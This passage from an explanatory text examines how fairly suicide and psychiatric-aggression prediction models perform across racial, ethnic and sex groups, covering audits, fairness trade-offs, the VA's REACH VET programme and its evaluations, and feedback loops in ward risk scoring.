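Even a separate AUC for each group can mislead, because it compares patients only with others in the same group, while the same threshold applies to everyone. Suppose three patients in one group will attempt suicide and score 8%, 6% and 4%, while everyone else in the group scores 2%. In a second group with half the risk, the three who will attempt suicide score 4%, 3% and 2%, and everyone else scores 1%. The model ranks patients perfectly within each group, so both AUCs are 1. But a threshold of 5% flags two of the three in the first group and nobody in the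 second.

Something like this probably happened to the Black patients in Coley's data. The models ranked them moderately well, but their recorded suicide rate was about a fifth of the white rate, so few of their visits reached the shared threshold. This doesn't explain the results for patients with no recorded race. They had the highest suicide rate, so the threshold should have caught a larger share of them than of any other group. It caught less than half the share it caught among white patients because the models could not distinguish those in danger from the rest.

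### Why the models did worse

Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) lists the researchers' possible explanations. Most are the recording problems already described: barriers to care, missed diagnoses and suicides recorded as accidents. Coley adds a statistical reason. The usual methods maximise accuracy over the whole population, so white patients dominate the result.

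The models' poorer performance for patients with no recorded race is harder to explain. In Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021), the psychiatrist Walter Wilson asks whether these patients distrust the health system or have so few appointments that nobody has recorded their race. Gregory Simon, a co-author of the audit, told the same publication that the team could not say which explanation was right, and that the samples might have been too small.

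Small samples are a serious worry for two of the groups. At the overall average of about four visits per death, the 65 visits by Black patients represent roughly 16 people, and the 21 by American Indian and Alaska Native patients roughly five, divided between the training and test halves. The regression's sensitivity among Black patients was 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 23%. Even 23% is far below the figure for white patients, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The audit's firmest finding is for patients with no recorded race. Their interval is 21% to 35%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

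### Do models of suicide attempts do better?

No health system was using the two audited models. Kaiser Permanente's clinics do use models that predict suicide attempts, and its Washington region audited its own model in the same way. The institute reports that this audit found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance, but its announcement includes no figures.

Papini, Hsin and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of a Prediction Model of Suicide Attempts Across Race and Ethnicity*, tested an existing model for predicting suicide attempts on 1,408,682 visits by 254,777 patients in Northern California. The AUC was 0.85 and varied little between groups. But the sensitivities, reported in Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023), varied a good deal. At 99% specificity, the model flagged 38% of the visits that preceded an attempt among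 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients (confidence interval 26% to 51%), and 7% among patients whose race was unreported or outside the listed groups (4% to 10%).

The AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that no clinic would use, so groups can have similar AUCs despite a fivefold difference at the top of the scale. At 95% specificity, sensitivity was lowest, at 28%, among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who also had the highest attempt rate. About 19 of every 1,000 of their visits preceded an attempt, and the model missed about 14 of those 19. It is fair to say that the model ranks patients well across groups, but a clinic that flags only the highest scores would not see good performance in every group.

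Differences between racial and ethnic groups can depend on whether a model predicts suicide attempts or suicide deaths, even in the same health systems. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, built models for both outcomes, using almost the same set of visits for the death models as Coley. Visits by Black patients preceded an attempt about three-quarters as often as visits by white patients (0.52% against 0.71%), but preceded a suicide less than a tenth as often (0.002% against 0.027%). A shared threshold therefore puts Black patients at a much greater disadvantage in a model of deaths. Attempts are also far more common than deaths, so a model has more examples to learn from in every group. A regression for attempts had AUCs between 0.830 and 0.861 across the known racial and ethnic groups. For the death models, the researchers did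 not calculate confidence intervals for three of the groups because they had so few deaths.

Suicide attempts were more common after women's visits, and suicide deaths were more common after men's. The labels also come from different sources, since clinicians record attempts and officials certify deaths. A model that predicts recorded attempts equally well across groups can still do worse for some of them, because the audit leaves out any attempt that no clinician coded.

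Not all models of suicide deaths fail in this way. Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits*, studied 2,069,170 visits for mental health problems or self-harm, 899 of which preceded a suicide, and found similar performance across race, ethnicity, age and sex. This may be because every patient in the study had a recent crisis on record. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* reports that models built in the large health systems, once recalibrated, also predicted suicide attempts and deaths accurately among American Indian patients.

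### What newer audits add

Later audits disagree partly because they compare different things. *Evaluating model generalizability*, by Josselyn and colleagues, tested models that predict suicide attempts at a Massachusetts health system in 2026 and found lower sensitivity and positive predictive value for Black patients than for white patients. In some tests, both measures were zero for Black patients. But the test data included only one Black patient with an attempt in primary care and twelve in mental health care. Sensitivity measured on one case can only be 0% or 100%, and even with twelve cases, a model whose true sensitivity is 50% could easily score anywhere from 25% to 75%. An audit this small can give reason to worry, but it can't establish how large a gap is or show that none exists.

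Josselyn and colleagues also compared how often the models flagged each group, using the rule of thumb that the lower rate should be at least four-fifths of the higher. For most of their racial comparisons, the ratio was below 0.6. But equal flag rates are a poor goal if a condition is more common in one group than another, as *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) points out.

Some gaps appear only when researchers compare patients by sex as well as race. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* used records from Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, and found mixed results by race alone but consistently better performance for men than for women. Among 1.2 million general outpatients, the model did better for white men than for white or Hispanic women on every measure. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization*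 studied a group that was 92% male. A model that used only administrative data had an AUC of 0.57 for men and 0.49 for women, the latter no better than chance. A more complex model reached 0.62 for men and 0.56 for women.

More reassuringly, *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients* found comparable error rates and calibration for Black and white patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who had received opioids. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* found AUCs of 0.79 for Black adolescents and 0.82 for white adolescents, a difference that chance could explain. In that study, Black adolescents had the higher recorded attempt rate (0.55% compared with 0.37%), so a shared threshold may not always work against the same group.

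The type of suicide a model is trained to predict also affects its fairness. *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) compared a model trained on firearm suicides with one trained on suicides by any method. The general model predicted firearm suicides better at the strictest threshold, but the firearm model was fairer by sex and race at every threshold. A health system using the strictest threshold may therefore have to trade some accuracy for fairness, and it also has to choose how to define fairness.

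### Why a model cannot be fair in every sense

Two common definitions of fairness are equal error rates and equal positive predictive value. A model has equal error rates if its sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in each group. It has equal positive predictive value if flagged patients are equally likely to have the outcome in each group. An imperfect model usually cannot satisfy both definitions when the outcome is more common in one group.

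Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of scores that predict reoffending, shows why with one equation. FPR is the false positive rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and *p* the base rate, meaning the share of the group that has the outcome:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

Suppose a model has a positive predictive value of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. In the first group, the base rate is 10%, and the model flags 60 of the 100 patients with the outcome. Half of all flags are wrong, so it also flags 60 of the 900 patients without the outcome, a false positive rate of 6.7%. In the second group, the base rate is 20%. The model flags 120 of the 200 patients with the outcome and 120 of the 800 without it, a false positive rate of 15%. Patients without the outcome are therefore more than twice as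 likely to be flagged in the second group.

With a better model for the second group, a developer could lower that group's false positive rate to 6.7% while keeping sensitivity at 60%. The model would then flag about 53 patients wrongly and 120 rightly. Its positive predictive value would rise to 69%, so the share of flags that are correct would now differ between the groups.

Whatever the threshold, the conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. With the same two exceptions, scores that are calibrated within each group cannot have equal averages across groups both for people who have the outcome and for people who do not.

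A gap in error rates therefore does not by itself show that a model is badly made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of 20,000 people in two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%. Although the scores were calibrated, the group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer missed cases at every shared threshold. Some of the difference between Black and white patients in Coley's audit could have the same cause. But the equation uses the true base rate, and the records give only the recorded rate. If officials miss more suicides in one group, part of the apparent conflict comes from bad data.

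### Does the flag bring help or restriction?

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, examined the American veterans' health system's suicide prediction model among patients who had recently used its services for people in contact with the courts, jails or prisons. In an average month, 362 per 100,000 of these patients attempted suicide or died by it, about ten times the rate for all patients. They made up 0.8% of all patients but 11.8% of the 0.1% whom the model flags as being at highest risk.

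| Attempt or death within 30 days | All patients | Patients in contact with the legal system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| False positive rate (calculated from the counts) | 0.09% | 1.4% |

If a flag leads to a phone call and an earlier appointment, the model favours veterans in contact with the legal system, because it finds twice as large a share of those in danger. If a flag led to detention, the same model would look harsh, because veterans in this group who were not going to attempt suicide were about 15 times as likely to be flagged as the average patient.

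When a flag brings help, the serious unfairness is a difference in sensitivity between groups, because people who need help are then less likely to be offered it in one group than in another. Even though the models were never used, Coley's results are troubling because outreach based on those models would have gone mostly to white patients, who already had better access to care. Levis, Dimambro and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high-suicide-risk*, found a similar pattern among 4,810 veterans who died by suicide in 2017 and 2018. The 452 whom the system's algorithm had classified as high-risk tended to be younger and white, while the others were more often Black, Native American or Pacific Islander. Those with the lowest apparent risk had the most missing data.

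With equal sensitivity, though, flags could be right less often for Black patients than for white patients. Suppose a health system set a separate threshold for Black patients that flagged 10% of their visits and caught 60% of the visits followed by a suicide. At the death rate in Coley's data, about 1 flag in 3,000 would be right, compared with about 1 in 630 for white patients with the same percentages. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a friendly phone call and the health system can afford the calls, but it would be indefensible if a flag leads to anything a patient might experience as a punishment.

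Unequal positive predictive value also matters. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, tested a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found that staff would need to screen 176 high-scoring Black patients to find one who went on to attempt suicide, compared with 373 high-scoring white patients. If high scores determined who got extra care, the Black patients who got it would on average have been at about twice the risk of the white patients who did.

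When a flag leads to restriction, such as an involuntary hospital stay, the main harm falls on people who would have been safe without it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that due process then requires equal false positive rates across groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a good reason for caution about this measure. A group's false positive rate falls if more low-risk people join it, because the number of wrongly flagged people stays the same while the number without the outcome grows. A clinic could therefore lower the rate by enrolling healthier patients from that group, without sparing anyone a wrongful flag. Making predictions less accurate for one group can also lower its rate, and people are then detained by chance rather than because they are at highest risk.

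In suicide prediction, when about 19 of every 20 flags are wrong, equal false positive rates would only spread wrongful restriction more evenly across groups. Shortreed and colleagues conclude that such low positive predictive values rule out relying on these models for coercive measures such as involuntary psychiatric holds. They also warn that the same response, such as a "wellness" check by the police, may harm some groups more than others. A flag meant as an offer of help can therefore become a restriction for some patients, and an audit of the scores alone would miss this.

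## What happened when the US veterans' health system used a suicide score nationwide?

The best-documented use of a suicide score in ordinary care is REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment), which the US Department of Veterans Affairs has run across its health system since 2017. Every month a model scores about six million patients, and staff contact those with the highest scores. In the department's own evaluations, flagged veterans had fewer recorded suicide attempts, but deaths did not fall.

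### From 381 variables to 61

The department began work on the model in 2013 with the National Institute of Mental Health. According to McCarthy, the researchers took data from 2009 to 2011 on every patient who died by suicide and on 1% of the patients who survived each month. They fitted a logistic regression with 381 variables to one part of the data and tested it on the other. Patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk died by suicide at 30 times the average rate.

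A model of that size was hard to run every month on millions of records, so the department asked Ronald Kessler of Harvard to help shrink it. The team used cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data held back from the fitting, to decide how many variables to keep. They then selected the variables with a penalised regression, a relative of LASSO. Kessler explains in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* that accuracy rises as a model gains variables, then levels off and eventually falls. The remaining 61 variables predicted about as well as the original 381. Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017) also tried more flexible methods. With the best of these, 10.7% of suicides were among the 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The methods differed little in sensitivity, and the department chose the regression.

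*Veteran Suicide* (2022), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, lists all 61 variables used in the score. A psychiatrist would expect many of them, such as suicide attempts in the past one, six and 18 months, depression, homelessness and recent discharge from a psychiatric ward. Others are less obvious, including arthritis, lupus, a statin prescription and the number of days the patient used the health system in a single month, seven months earlier. The selection procedure was designed to find the smallest combination of variables that predicted well, so the list can include variables that don't cause suicide and may omit some risk factors.

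### What a flag sets in motion

The programme sets its threshold by rank rather than probability, flagging veterans whose scores are in the top 0.1% at each of about 140 facilities. That came to between 16 and 46 veterans at each of the seven facilities that GAO examined in June 2021. This keeps the workload predictable, but a veteran who would be flagged at one facility may not be flagged at another with sicker patients.

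A coordinator at each facility has a week to find a suitable clinician for every newly flagged veteran. The clinician then has another week to check the veteran's record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments, and to contact the veteran. The clinician explains the raised statistical risk and offers extra care, which may include a safety plan (a list of coping strategies that they write together). If the veteran is flagged again the next month, the clinician decides whether to make contact again.

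Facilities took some time to do this reliably. McCarthy's figures, combined in the last row, show how many flagged veterans staff actually reached.

| | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician reviewed the veteran's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff tried to contact the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Contact attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |
| Flagged veterans reached (calculated) | 32% | 61% | 88% |

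It is less clear how many of these veterans the system would otherwise have overlooked. GAO found that 76% of the 98,814 veterans flagged between February 2017 and June 2021 had no earlier high-risk warning, which clinicians add to records by hand. But officials at all seven facilities told GAO that most flagged veterans were already in care and known to them. About 72% of flags were repeats, and the model flagged more than 1,400 veterans over 20 times each. The department's unpublished evaluations suggested that the model might mostly flag people who already received the department's most intensive mental health care.

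One facility official thought the programme most helped patients such as those with newly diagnosed cancer, who were often in hospital but had no contact with mental health staff. The department has proposed a similar pilot that would randomly assign high-risk patients who are disengaging from treatment to receive outreach.

### Three subtractions

Without random assignment, it is difficult to tell what the programme changed. Patients tend to enter the top risk tier when they are doing badly, often after a suicide attempt or a hospital stay, and many would improve even without the programme, an effect called regression to the mean.

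McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* by using a method called triple differences. They first measured how each outcome changed from the six months before a veteran entered the top tier to the six months after. They then subtracted the change over the same period among patients just below the threshold, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%, who were not flagged. Finally, they ran the formula on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, made the same comparison between the two tiers and subtracted the result. The four groups contained 173,313 people, of whom 40,816 were in the top tier during the programme.

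| Change over the two six-month periods | Completed outpatient appointments | Share with a recorded suicide attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier, 2017–2018 | +3.94 | −10 points |
| Next tier, 2017–2018 | +1.53 | −4 points |
| Difference during the programme | +2.41 | −6 points |
| Top tier, 2014–2015 | +4.38 | −7 points |
| Next tier, 2014–2015 | +2.36 | −3 points |
| Difference before the programme | +2.02 | −4 points |
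| Triple difference | +0.39 | −2 points |

In a before-and-after comparison, the programme would have appeared to reduce recorded attempts by 10 percentage points, but attempts had fallen by 7 points in the same tier when nobody was calling these patients.

For every 100 flagged veterans, there were about 31 more completed appointments, 8 fewer psychiatric admissions and 3 fewer days with an emergency visit over six months than expected, after adjustment for age and sex. Among veterans with no safety plan in the previous two years, the chance of getting one rose by 8 percentage points. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not change significantly.

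Recorded attempts fell by 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6) after adjustment for age and sex, compared with 2 points without adjustment. Age and sex differed little between the groups, so it is surprising that adjusting for them more than doubled the estimate. The smaller figure seems safer to rely on.

The table also shows that flagged veterans' appointments rose by less than those of their predecessors in 2014–2015. The programme shows a benefit only because the rise in the next tier shrank even more, which weakens the result for appointments. For most other outcomes, including attempts, the groups were already diverging before anyone received a flag. McCarthy and colleagues describe these earlier trends as close to zero, but some of the effects are also small.

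### What can a recorded attempt show?

This study counted suicide attempts using reports from staff at each site. McCarthy says such reports identify only about one in three suicides among the system's patients.

The triple-differences method cancels out under-reporting if it is the same in both tiers or stays the same over time. It can't correct for a change in reporting that the programme itself causes. McCarthy and colleagues point out that staff who pay closer attention to flagged veterans may hear of more attempts, in which case the true benefit is larger than the measured one. But the true benefit could also be smaller. Flagged veterans had fewer emergency visits and admissions, where staff learn about attempts, and some veterans may hide an attempt after hearing that the hospital considers them high-risk. The fall in recorded attempts is encouraging, but the size of the true fall is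 uncertain.

Deaths are a more reliable measure because the researchers took them from national death records, which don't depend on how closely a clinic follows its patients. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged veterans died by suicide (0.28%), compared with 92 of 36,602 in the same tier before the programme (0.25%). In the tier below, the rate fell from 0.18% to 0.16%. The study found no statistically significant effect on suicide deaths. Detecting a 10% reduction would have taken at least 430,598 observations, about three times as many as the study had.

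In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) extended the analysis to veterans flagged up to June 2021 and followed some of them for two years. They used hazard ratios, which compare death rates in two groups. Before the programme, the top tier's suicide rate over six months was 1.40 times that of the tier below. During the programme, it was 1.65 times. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1.18, whereas a result below 1 would suggest that the programme prevented suicides.

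| Follow-up | Suicides in the data | Ratio for suicide (95% confidence interval) | Ratio for death from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 566 | 1.18 (0.83 to 1.69) | 1.03 (0.93 to 1.15) |
| 12 months | 841 | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.67) | 1.04 (0.95 to 1.13) |
| 24 months | 904 | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) | 1.03 (0.95 to 1.12) |

The two-year result is compatible with anything from a fall in suicides of almost a third to a rise of almost a quarter. The researchers calculated that a study would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over 12 months. The programme flags only about 22,000 new veterans a year, so a study of this design would take well over a decade to reach that number.

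These results are consistent with a modest benefit, but they do not support stronger claims about the programme. Neither evaluation found that it saved lives, although David Shulkin, who led the department when the programme began, told Government Executive that research had shown it making a difference "in saving veterans lives".

Dent and colleagues suggest that outreach may prevent attempts without preventing deaths because people who die by suicide differ from those who survive an attempt. Those who die tend to be older, are more often men, have more physical illness and use more lethal methods. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it assumes that attempts did fall.

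### The suicides outside the flagged tier

Even a very effective response to the flags would have prevented few of the suicides among the system's patients. Harris and colleagues applied the 61-variable model to five months of data from 2018. On average, 179 patients died by suicide in the 30 days after scoring, and only 3.4 of them (1.9%) were among the 6,276 patients flagged in the top 0.1% of scores. The positive predictive value for death was therefore 0.054%, or about 1 death per 1,850 flagged patients. Even a perfect model would have had a positive predictive value of only 2.8%, because far more patients were flagged than died.

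At those rates, about 41 flagged veterans a year die by suicide within a month of being scored. Preventing a tenth of those deaths would save about four people a year, out of more than 2,100 patients who die by suicide. The programme was already running in 2018, so the count omits any deaths it prevented, but the evaluations give little reason to think there were many.

Flagging more people would help only up to a point. In Levis and colleagues' data, the top 1% of scores contained 9.4% of the patients who died by suicide, so a tenfold increase in outreach would still have missed nine in ten. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams already made it hard to pursue veterans who didn't respond. Kessler argues for a separate model, applied only to veterans who had recently been in hospital, which he says would find three times as many of those who go on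 to die by suicide for the same money and effort.

A model of this kind cannot score people who have no records in the system. Government Executive reports that 49.6% of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had used neither the department's health services nor its benefits. In its 2018 prevention strategy, which GAO cites, the department accepted that outreach to a small high-risk group could not significantly lower the overall suicide rate. Slayton (2026), in *Suicide rate among military veterans sees little change, VA data shows*, reports 6,488 veteran suicides in 2024, slightly fewer than the year before. That total is far too crude a measure to show whether the programme works.

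### The Fuller Project investigation

In May 2024, the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom that covers women's issues, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 61-variable model favoured white men. The model included terms for divorced men and widowed men but no equivalent terms for any group of women. It left out military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service) and violence by an intimate partner, both of which are linked to suicide among female veterans. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell the department's screeners that they experienced military sexual trauma. The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, a longer version of the story, adds that the model ignored whether veterans were gay, bisexual or transgender, although the department's researchers had found higher suicide risks in these groups.

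Matthew Miller, the department's director of suicide prevention, replied that its researchers had considered military sexual trauma among hundreds of variables but dropped it because it was not one of the strongest predictors. He said that being a man, especially a white man, predicted suicide better, and that divorce or the death of a spouse predicted it in men but not in women.

Miller's account may well be accurate, but it doesn't resolve the complaint. The procedure selected predictors for accuracy across all patients, and most patients who die by suicide are men. If women accounted for 7 in every 100 suicides, a predictor that helped the model catch another third of the women's suicides would raise its overall sensitivity by only about 2 percentage points. The procedure could easily discard that predictor in favour of one slightly more useful for men. Joy Ilem of the organisation Disabled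 American Veterans told the Fuller Project that she expected something better tailored to women, because the department's own researchers had found different risk factors in women and men.

The terms for men are easier to defend, because male veterans do have a higher suicide rate and a calibrated model has to give them higher scores on average. Women needed the model to better identify which of them were in danger.

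The investigation established what went into the formula, but not how many women the formula missed. Women made up 7.0% of the flagged veterans in the 2021 evaluation and 7.5% of the tier below. An auditor would need to know what share of the women who died by suicide had been flagged to judge whether that is too few, but the department declined to release data on flagged veterans without a formal freedom of information request.

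### Version 2.0

The department has used a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, since June 2025. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, a Military.com article, the new version includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. The department therefore answered one complaint by giving the model more information about women's risks and the other by removing information about race.

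The researchers describe the new model in a 2026 paper in *BMJ Mental Health*. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of that paper, says they built it with data on more than 7 million veterans observed from 2016 to 2019. It combines several models and uses 650 predictors, some of which describe the area where a veteran lives. The summary reports better identification of cases and "equitable performance across demographic groups", but it gives no figures for any group and doesn't specify which definition of fairness the model meets. Because a flag in this programme brings an offer of help, the most useful figure would be the sensitivity in each group at the 0.1% threshold.

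Adding military sexual trauma to the model can raise a woman's score only if she has disclosed it. Anonymous surveys suggest that more than two in three female veterans may have experienced it, twice the share who tell their clinicians, according to the Military.com article. The model's data also end in 2019, before the 24% rise in female veterans' suicide rate between 2020 and 2021 that the Fuller Project reported.

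Adding predictors for a specific group does not always improve predictions either. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* tested this for veterans in contact with the courts or prisons. Refitting the old model to those patients alone reduced the share of cases it missed from 55.1% to 52.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding four predictors based on staff experience, including family discord and severe pain, made the predictions slightly worse.

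### Does removing race make the model fairer?

The argument for removing race is that nobody should have to meet a stricter standard for help because of their race. In the old model, a white man could get a higher score than a Black man whose record was otherwise identical. Removing race ends that direct difference, but other variables can still give a model much of the same information.

A hypothetical health system has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients and enough staff to contact 600 of them. More of the white patients have antidepressant prescriptions. A model that uses only race and prescription status gives each patient the recorded rate for patients who match on both. If race is removed from the model, all patients with the same prescription status get the same score.

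| Patients | Number | Recorded attempts | Score with race | Score without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, with prescription | 600 | 36 | 6% | 5.3% |
| White, no prescription | 400 | 12 | 3% | 2.4% |
| Black, with prescription | 300 | 12 | 4% | 5.3% |
| Black, no prescription | 700 | 14 | 2% | 2.4% |

With race in the model, all 600 flags go to white patients. The model catches 36 of the 48 recorded attempts among white patients (75%) and none of the 26 among Black patients. Without race, 900 patients tie for the highest score. If staff choose 600 of them at random, they will contact about 400 white and 200 Black patients, and catch 24 attempts among the white patients (50%) and 8 among the Black patients (31%). Removing race therefore shrinks the gap from 75 points to 19, but also lowers the total number of attempts caught from 36 to 32. A gap remains because prescriptions still make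 white patients more likely to get the highest score.

Whether those four attempts are a real loss depends on how accurate the records are. If staff fail to record many attempts by Black patients, the model with race was partly predicting whose attempts get recorded, and the loss from removing race is smaller than it seems. If the recorded rates are right, the model without race overestimates risk for Black patients and underestimates it for white patients.

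Removing race from the model can also hurt the group the change is supposed to protect. If Black patients had attempted suicide more often than white patients with the same prescriptions, including race would have raised their scores, and removing it would have shifted some help to people at lower risk.

The veterans' data suggest that the other variables matter a good deal. Levis and colleagues found that the old model had placed 10.1% of the white patients who died by suicide in its top 1%, but only 5.9% of the Black patients who did. That model used race, so the race term may account for part of the gap. But the patients with lower scores had also used less mental health care, and a model that counts psychiatric admissions and prescriptions will give them low scores even if it leaves out race. Version 2.0 has more than ten times as many variables, including the area-level ones, and because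 many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, an address can reveal a lot about race.

The department could answer the question for its own patients by fitting version 2.0 with and without race and comparing how many suicides and attempts each model identifies in each group at the top 0.1% threshold. It would have to keep recording race to do this, even though the model no longer uses it.

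## Why is predicting aggression on psychiatric wards especially contested?

On a psychiatric ward, staff who expect a patient to become aggressive may lock him in a seclusion room, strap him to a bed or inject him with a sedative, whereas a flag in the veterans' programme leads to a phone call and perhaps an earlier appointment. Lee, Buchman and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, point out that judging a patient likely to become aggressive can also keep him in hospital, because many mental health laws allow the detention of people who pose a danger to others. The laws in Italy, Spain and Sweden omit that criterion and rely on the need for treatment.

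Aggression also differs from suicide in how the outcome is recorded. Staff record aggression in incident reports, and the person writing the report may have known the patient's risk score, watched the patient because of it and taken part in the confrontation. An official who certifies a suicide has usually never seen the dead person's score.

Violence on psychiatric wards is common. *Modifiable risk factors for inpatient violence in psychiatric hospital* cites a review of nearly 70,000 inpatients, in which an average of 32% were violent. The paper argues that better prediction could direct extra treatment to the patients at highest risk and let some low-risk patients move to less secure settings. Prediction could therefore lead to either more or less restriction.

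### Nurses already score the risk

Many wards use short checklists. Nurses using the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA) give one point for each of seven behaviours they have recently seen: irritability, impulsivity, unwillingness to follow directions, sensitivity to provocation, anger when staff deny a request, negative attitudes and verbal threats. The Brøset Violence Checklist has six items: confusion, irritability, boisterousness, physical threats, verbal threats and attacks on objects. Its guidelines call for immediate preventive measures and a plan for managing an attack when a patient scores three or more, according to *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*.

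Two of the DASA items, refusing directions and losing one's temper over a denied request, measure friction with staff as much as a trait of the patient. Each behaviour can occur only after a member of staff has given a direction or denied a request.

*Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings* (Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2024) tested the DASA on 3,819 patients at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, a large psychiatric hospital in Toronto. It compared 88,124 daily scores with each patient's first violent incident, which could be verbal or physical.

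| DASA score | Number of scores | Violent incident within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 69,634 | 217 (0.3%) |
| 2–3 | 11,747 | 172 (1.5%) |
| 4–7 | 6,743 | 245 (3.6%) |

The scale had an AUC of 0.73. At a threshold of 4, it caught 39% of the incidents, and about 96 of every 100 high scores were false alarms. False alarms were so common because violence on any given day was rare, even though about one patient in six became violent during the study. Low base rates cause much the same problem in suicide prediction.

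Some of those false alarms may have involved patients who would have become aggressive if staff had not sedated them. Staff gave as-needed medication to 59% of patients with a high score, compared with 14% of those with a low one. Moscovici and colleagues therefore think their figures understate how well the scale predicts aggression.

### What happens after a high score?

*Interventions following a high violence risk assessment score* (Kaunomäki, Jokela and colleagues, 2017) used the files of a Finnish admission ward to examine what staff did when a patient's DASA score reached 4. Over six months, 64 patients received 217 such scores. Staff recorded 22 violent incidents in the same period, eight of them physical.

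Staff intervened after 91% of the high scores. Of 400 interventions, 134 were as-needed oral medication, 63 were seclusion and 43 were a focused talk with a nurse. Staff also gave 15 injections without consent and used mechanical restraint nine times. The next day's score was significantly lower only after a mixed group of other interventions, including a walk outdoors, a relative's visit and a firm word about boundaries. The analysis adjusted for the patient's starting score, but staff probably secluded the patients who worried them most, so the comparison can't show that seclusion was ineffective.

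Aggression did not fall after a Dutch ward introduced a set of rating scales. Florisse and Delespaul (2020), in *Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward*, compared 26 weeks before the change with 26 weeks after it. The average seclusion lengthened from 20.5 to 30.9 hours, and staff gave involuntary medication 86 times, up from 75. Nurses reported more stress and felt less safe.

However, *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation* reports that in a 2008 randomised trial, systematic scoring with the Brøset checklist reduced violent events by 41% and coercive measures by 27%. A second randomised trial, from 2011, also found less violence. These trials deserve more weight than a study of one ward with no comparison group, and they are the best evidence that structured prediction can benefit patients as well as staff. But they tested checklists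 that nurses filled in and then discussed, so a computer-generated score may not have the same effect.

The effect also depends on how a hospital intends to use the score. *East London Modified-Broset as Decision-Making Tool to Predict Seclusion* defends seclusion as safe and effective in selected cases and proposes a modified Brøset scale to standardise decisions about it. Standardising might stop a frightened nurse from secluding someone on instinct, but it would also tie coercion directly to the score, making every false positive more harmful.

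### Can a score make itself come true?

Critics worry about a feedback loop. A patient gets a high score, so staff watch him more closely. They notice and record outbursts that they would have missed or let pass in another patient. If the model counts past incidents, the new reports raise his next score. If developers later retrain the model on the ward's records, the reports also become examples of aggression that the model learns from.

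Suppose two patients each have ten outbursts in a month, and a model has flagged one of them as likely to be aggressive. Staff report six of the flagged patient's outbursts and three of the other's. The records now show the flagged patient as twice as aggressive, although both behaved the same way. An auditor who checked the model against these records would conclude that the flag was right.

The feedback loop can also change how a patient behaves. If several tense nurses crowd a patient because of his high risk score, he may lash out when he otherwise would not have.

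The feedback loop can also lead a model to underestimate risk. If nurses respond to a flag by calming the patient, there is no incident to report, and a retrained model may learn to treat his warning signs as harmless and stop flagging the patients whom the flags had helped.

The Toronto test of the DASA shows how staff responses can become part of the outcome a scale is meant to predict. To catch incidents missing from the reporting system, Moscovici and colleagues also counted seclusion, mechanical restraint and chemical restraint when staff gave harm to others as the reason. This is sensible if staff act only after an attack, but if a high score led them to seclude a patient as a precaution, the seclusion could count as the violence the score had predicted. This error would make the scale look more accurate than it is. Prevented incidents have the opposite effect, and the data do not show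 which effect is larger.

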